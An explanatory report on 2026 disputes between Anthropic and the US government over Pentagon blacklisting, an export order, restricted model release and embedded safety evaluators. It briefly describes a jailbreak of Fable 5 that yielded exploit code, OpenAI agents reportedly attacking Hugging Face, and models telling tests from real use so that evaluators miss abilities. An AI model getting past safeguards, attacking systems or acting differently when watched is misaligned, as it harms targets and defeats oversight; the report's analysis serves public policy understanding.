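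Anthropic had to bring two cases, both filed on 9 March, because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to an appeals court (Anthropic's petition, 2026). The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, both of which went beyond section 3252. That section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not from other agencies or from a contractor's unrelated business.

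Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Since then, military contractors have been unable to use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies have been free to buy it.

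### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

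The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it had not shown this. The military had accepted the same two limits for two years while praising Claude, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Lin also found little support for the alleged danger. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the military has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition and should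 have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected only a claim about the separation of powers and some claims against individual agencies.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based much of the D.C. Circuit's decision on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on their reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, regardless of its reasons. Section 3252, by contrast, uses words that imply hostility, so the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under that law.

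*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. According to the opinion, as quoted by MeriTalk, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

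The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, and that giving the company a chance to object afterwards was enough. It rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only conduct that is similarly subversive or deceptive. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, an online software company could count as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

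The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible, but the courts disagreed about the motive. Katsas took the continued negotiations as a sign that the Pentagon cared about the contract. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have punished Anthropic in public and then made a deal in private. They may have disagreed partly because they judged different measures. A dispute over terms can explain why the military would remove Claude from its own systems, but not easily why the Treasury had to stop using it too, or why a contractor couldn't buy it for unrelated work.

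Lin and the majority also described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin called the two limits purely contractual. She traced refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to its use of the ordinary commercial model, a problem Anthropic helped fix. The majority was more concerned with what Anthropic might train into future versions. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon is already running, but it decides how to train the next one.

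On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had announced no decision, and neither side had announced a settlement. If Anthropic loses again, it can ask the Supreme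 Court to take the case.

### Can a military depend on a product that may refuse?

The government's best argument is that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't want to sabotage anything, as the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues. If Claude helped run a missile defence system and treated an unusual interception as a forbidden autonomous attack, the crew would have seconds to find another way to fire. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. Tests before deployment would catch many refusals, but they can't reproduce every situation in a war, and they could miss a backdoor.

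There is also a democratic argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. If every supplier wrote its own rules for war, the armed forces would have to follow the strictest set.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security threat, because any developer, including those that signed the clause, could train hidden refusals into its model. Michael has also described Anthropic's terms more broadly than the court record does. In November he said on CNBC that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The record shows that by then Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two limits.

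Anthropic's best argument is that it told the Pentagon about the limits on its product from the start. The Pentagon accepted them, used the product for two years and then wanted different terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where a product fails, and an unreliable weapon could kill the wrong people.

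The government's actions help Anthropic's case. The government kept Claude in service during the phase-out and used it to support operations in the Iran war. From April it also worked with the company on Mythos, a new model good at finding security flaws. An army at war might reasonably keep a system it distrusts because removing it overnight would be worse, but that doesn't explain why the government would start new projects with the same supplier.

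### How the pressure worked

The $200 million contract was the smallest part of the pressure on Anthropic. The company expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It made these forecasts for a lawsuit, and Lin's injunction prevented some of the losses.

The damage to Anthropic spread because other customers had to guess what the government would do next. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. A contractor that can choose among several good models loses little by switching as a precaution. Even a narrow ban encourages this, because the rules forbid using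 Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract. A contractor may not know whether that includes accounting software with Claude inside, so it may remove Claude everywhere.

Competitors made the threat credible. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Each new supplier made Anthropic easier to replace and reduced the practical effect of its refusal, because the military could try the same uses with another model.

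### What protected Anthropic

The courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Lin blocked the widest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but agencies had begun cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post. The Pentagon's own exclusion has stayed in force. Even a complete victory in court wouldn't restore the contract, because Lin's orders leave the military free to choose another supplier.

Having many customers probably helped more. Public use of Claude rose after the dispute, according to Harris and Cho. In October the government's central purchasing agency agreed a 40 per cent discount on Claude for federal, state and local bodies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's unverified claim that about 500 such bodies now use it. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul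 dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that depended on one military contract would have found it much harder to refuse. But Anthropic's success also weakened its legal case, because the D.C. Circuit cited its soaring valuation as a reason to doubt that the label had harmed it.

The weakest protection was a common position among developers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they signed it in a personal capacity while their employers did business with the Pentagon. Trade associations also supported Anthropic, mainly because their members feared similar treatment. If the leading developers had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a worse model. But each company could win business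 by dropping the limits, and competitors who agree on terms for a customer may violate antitrust law. Developers could avoid both problems by asking Congress to write the limits into law, which would also answer the objection that a private company was making military policy.

### Where procurement ends and coercion begins

A government is free to stop buying a product, as Lin said in the ruling. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end, or cancelled it and bought from someone else. Anthropic would have lost money, but this would not have been coercion, since no company has a right to a military contract. A useful test for coercion is whether a measure would make sense for a buyer that only wanted a product it could rely on.

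| Measure | Does it help the military get a reliable product? |
|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's contract | Yes |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems | Yes, where a refusal could affect the system |
| Ordering civilian agencies to stop using Claude | Hardly, since their needs are different |
| Banning contractors from any business with Anthropic | No |
| Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Perhaps, but Anthropic could no longer refuse the sale |

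By this test, the first two measures are procurement, although the "supply chain risk" label adds a stigma that an ordinary cancellation would not. The third and fourth mainly make it harder for the company to refuse. The last is coercion, even if it produces a useful product, because it takes away an ordinary seller's freedom to refuse. A democracy may sometimes have good reason to compel a company in an emergency, but it should then use a law written for that purpose and accept that law's safeguards.

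Anthropic kept its two limits despite the pressure, but the dispute showed other developers what can happen to a company that refuses. The D.C. Circuit's decision also makes the threat easier to repeat. If training a model to refuse a task is enough for a designation, officials can threaten almost any developer with one during a negotiation, and a company that gives in will never bring the question to court.

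## Control over release: the June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The government had used export law to control AI chips since 2022, but never before to control access to a working model.

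### The letter and the rules behind it

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model three days earlier. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes, while Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately.

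Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a named export. The department normally extends export controls by publishing a rule, which takes time and often involves public comment. An is-informed letter applies at once, and the public may never see it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

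The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague, the law counts this as an export to France. The rule normally excludes permanent residents.

### Why everyone lost access

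Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and a network address, none of which proves citizenship. Blocking foreign network addresses would have cut off Americans abroad while still allowing access to foreign citizens in the United States.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A request may therefore come from a program working for dozens of employees whom Anthropic can't identify. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. To prepare for another such order, a developer might have to check passports, which would burden every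 customer and create a new store of private data to protect.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thinks it would make recruiting abroad much harder for American developers if it lasted.

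### The security dispute

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it. The technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can make a model impossible to trick.

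Anthropic later reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

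Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department praised safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate.

Nationality also has little to do with the danger that officials described. An American criminal could use a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) as easily as a foreign criminal could, yet the order left Anthropic free to keep serving Americans. Officials may have turned to export law because they had no general power to recall an unsafe model. A second worry fits export law better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government thought some partners with access to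 Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

### From shutdown to withdrawal

Opposition grew quickly. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked him in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do before it could sell freely again.

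On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, whose access he had cut off two weeks earlier. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

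He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Some of this extended work it was already doing with the government. But when Lutnick eased the order, he cited Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on standards and releases, so he had obtained more than a repair to one safeguard.

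### Does export law cover access to a model?

How far the department's authority goes depends on what it was trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the order might control | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because someone can transfer them like other technology | Foreign staff who handle the weights, but not ordinary users, who never receive them |
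| Dangerous answers | Arguably, because the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreigners who ask for such answers |
| Any use of the model | Poorly, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's order took the broadest approach. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill is evidence that the department lacked that power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt.

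The letter cited two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The members of Congress understood that law to require consultation with other agencies and the public, and asked whether the department had done this first. The second allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but calls it unprecedented to restrict all foreigners worldwide because of it.

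No court ruled on these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Legion has employees in Canada who lost access. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case once access returned.

The restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies, in force since 19 November, have a stronger legal basis. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes them as controls on the chips. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so the department doesn't have to argue that remote use is itself an export.

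The same November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold was crude, but developers could work out in advance whether a model crossed it, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no such threshold.

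### Protection or pressure?

The best argument for the power is its speed. If a new model did let ordinary users break into banks or power stations, a rule that took six months to write would come too late. An order could also make a developer cut off a foreign partner that might pass access to a rival state. The developer may have commercial reasons to keep the partner, and the government may know things about the partner that the developer doesn't.

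A nationality rule, though, gives the developer only limited protection. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, and the distillation campaigns allegedly used false identities to get around its ban. A stricter rule would stop honest foreigners before it stopped people who lie about who they are. The deemed export rule would not have kept Google's files from Linwei Ding either, because he was a permanent resident when he copied them. The shutdown also took the models away from defenders who were using them to find and fix flaws.

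The order was a very effective way to pressure Anthropic. The company lost its most capable public model within hours and could not restore it without Lutnick's consent. It still had older models to sell, but a company whose income depended on its newest model would have been in serious trouble. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had the model back in under three weeks, whereas its case against the Pentagon's first designation took more than five months to reach a final ruling. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider negotiating too. This is sensible advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will decide whether the government has the authority it claims.

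The order also affected companies that did not receive it. On 2 June President Trump had created a voluntary process for the government to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, developers saw from the export order that the government could restrict a model it was unhappy with. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

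Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. CEPA, a think tank, objects that a corporate complaint led the government to disable a model it had reviewed before launch. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's large investors, and Lutnick lifted the order after a technical fix. It seems more likely that the government reacted hastily to an alarming report than that it planned to punish Anthropic, although the suspicion is hard to dispel while the evidence stays secret.

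Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could let officials act as quickly as they can under an emergency order, but require them to show their evidence within days and allow the developer to appeal.

### Countries that rely on American models

Users in allied countries lost the models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that another government can now take it away. The paper, an August draft that has not been peer reviewed, cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All 50 top-ranked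 models come from those two countries.

They compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The June order gave allies a similar reason to look for alternatives. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

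In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But losing its security tools would leave a hospital in Lyon just as exposed, even if Washington wasn't targeting Europe. American institutions also regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners four days later.

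Few countries can replace the leading American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars. About 70 per cent of national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so a country that stops relying on American models may rely on American chips and cloud services instead.

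They think a country with little AI industry could instead run open-weight models on servers it controls, for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. No foreign government can switch off a copy the country already holds. The copy would be good enough for much routine defence, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but it would lag on harder tasks. In a British and American test of 41 recent software flaws, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards switched off.

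Open models carry political risks too. China could stop its companies from publishing later versions, and by July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the computers and staff to run them. An American developer may lose each customer that follows this advice, and foreign sales help pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

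## Staying open: restricted models and embedded evaluators

The June order cut users off from Anthropic's models against the company's wishes, but developers also shut people out by choice. Anyone who can read a developer's methods, run its models or examine its systems is a possible route for theft. A developer that shuts them all out also loses people who would have improved its work or noticed its mistakes.

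### Three kinds of openness

A developer can publish its research, release its weights, or let outsiders inspect its models and practices. It can do any of these without the others.

| Kind of openness | Who benefits | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Other researchers, who can use and check the methods; the developer, when it recruits | Methods that improve every later model |
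| Releasing weights | Users who want a copy that nobody can withdraw; researchers; small companies | A working model whose safeguards the attacker can remove |
| Letting outsiders inspect | The public, customers and governments that need to judge the danger | More people who know secrets and could leak them |

Openness is also a matter of degree. In 2017, Bostrom described Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as highly open because they regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences. He noted that they could have gone further by putting live webcams and microphones in their laboratories. He also explained that secrecy hurts even a selfish company, because talented young researchers prefer employers that let them build their reputations by publishing.

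### What sharing does to a race

Bostrom expects more openness to do good in the near term, mainly by spreading useful techniques. In the long term, he is concerned with the control problem, which is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

Shared methods make the control problem harder because they narrow the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a long lead could complete this work and stay ahead. At today's pace, a leader that stopped for six months would probably lose its position long before it finished. It would probably also lose its position if its safe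 system ran much more slowly than an unsafe one.

The effect on the political problem is mixed. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But it also means more parties have to agree before anyone can enforce a common rule, such as one against a weapon that is cheap to build and hard to stop. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the closer race is bad on balance for humanity's long-term survival.

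He makes exceptions for safety techniques and a project's goals, which he thinks developers should generally share. He also sees a case for publishing early and closing later, since anything published long before the critical period will have spread by then anyway. But a developer's promise to share isn't believable if it can close whenever it likes.

### When knowing the score adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

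Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The follower can still win by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. It will do so if that leaves any chance of avoiding disaster, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, so that the follower would need a safety level below zero to win. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

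The table gives the general rule for the winner's safety level in three cases, where *x* is the winner's skill and *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The other columns give the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. For the bitter rivals, *e* is 1 and skill matters a good deal (*μ* = 2). For the milder rivals, *e* and *μ* are both 0.5.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two bitter rivals | Five bitter rivals | Two milder rivals |
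|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | *μ* / (*en*) | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's skill | *Δ* / *e* | 42% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race, but it knows that doing so adds risk. Once teams know their own skill, the weak ones take risks, although a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's skill is known to all, even a very skilled leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

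Today's developers can read their own benchmark scores, so complete ignorance is hardly an option. The practical choice is between keeping progress private and letting rivals see it. Seeing each other's progress increases the danger for the two bitter rivals but reduces it for the milder pair. The size of the lead also matters. A leader that reveals a large lead can take full safety precautions because no follower can catch it by taking risks, whereas a narrow lead pushes both teams to cut corners.

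The model also leaves out much of what disclosure is for. It has one race with one winner, and the teams can't talk, sign agreements or inspect each other. Every team dislikes every other equally, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces progress by the same amount, although a safer product may in practice sell better. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust-building that would reduce enmity and so make the race safer. Their result is a good reason to be careful about revealing that a race between enemies is close, but it doesn't show that secrecy is safer in general.

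### Open weights as protection

Some people think the best protection is to let anyone download the model. Nobody would then need to steal it, and a government that seized the company would gain little because copies would already be running elsewhere. Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He thinks openness about science and code makes nationalisation less likely because it spreads development across companies and countries, leaving less for a government to take.

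Supporters also worry about who controls AI if it stays closed. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create very general AI in a few hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a study of open models. LeCun argues that proprietary systems that control what everyone reads are a greater near-term danger than misuse of open ones.

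The protection covers only what the developer has released, so its next model, staff and chips are still worth attacking. Publishing the weights may shift competition to computing power, which Bostrom considers easier for governments to control than a breakthrough in methods. It also would not necessarily reassure a rival state that has far fewer chips to run the same model.

Publishing a model also has permanent drawbacks. Criminals can use the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it when someone finds a new danger. The developer gives up any lead it might have used for safety work, such as the six months in Bostrom's example.

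A developer could limit these drawbacks by releasing each model a year late. Open models already trail the best closed ones by less than that, so a year-old model would give rivals little they didn't already have, and defenders would have had time to prepare. But the delay would also remove most of the protection, because a thief wants the model that the developer has not yet released. Open weights protect users who fear losing access much more than they protect the leading developer.

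### Restricted release

In 2026 the leading American developers tried a compromise for their models with the strongest hacking abilities. They kept the weights private and limited who could use the models. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it restricted Mythos 5 in the same way. OpenAI instead restricted some functions of a single model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

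Defenders get a head start. The developer also knows its customers, so it can watch for distillation more easily than on a service with millions of accounts. But it gives up sales, and smaller organisations that also need defending have to wait for access.

The choice of partners soon became political, as with the Commerce Department's list of more than 100 organisations approved for Mythos 5. A list that long also gives attackers many possible routes to the model. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder use its access, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 63 per cent.

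The public may not hear about such an intrusion. The organisation has to notice it and tell the developer, and then someone has to publish it, although both have a reputation to protect. Some organisations do publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a developer may not know what has happened. OpenAI, for example, was late to discover that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that only approved people have used a restricted model.

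Restricted release also prevents independent researchers from testing the most capable systems, and some systems are not released at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Outsiders can examine these models only if Anthropic invites them.

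### The pledge to host evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its systems. OpenAI soon made the same promise. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

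The terms under negotiation were less generous at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

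Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced terms closer to the promise. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

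METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's consent to publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

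OpenAI moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. The company had just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and evaluators will learn much less if staff avoid them, whatever the reason for the firings.

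### How independent are they?

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a partnership, under which Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

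METR depends less on its hosts. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although developers give it free use of their models. But it still needs permission to enter. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

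The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) explains. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also have legal authority, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them.

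### One more person with access

The knowledge that makes an evaluator useful also makes them a security risk. To judge whether a model might deceive its testers, an evaluator needs to know how the developer trained it and how its safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an outsider who sees only a model's answers may miss a dangerous ability. But rivals also want to know how the model was trained, and an evaluator who sees many teams' work undoes some of the compartmentalisation that protects algorithmic insights.

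Six evaluators add little to a workforce of thousands. The greater concern is that evaluators work for several developers. An evaluator who has seen a method succeed at Anthropic could unintentionally reveal it at OpenAI, perhaps by asking an unusually good question. Evaluators may also take their next job at a competitor. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another.

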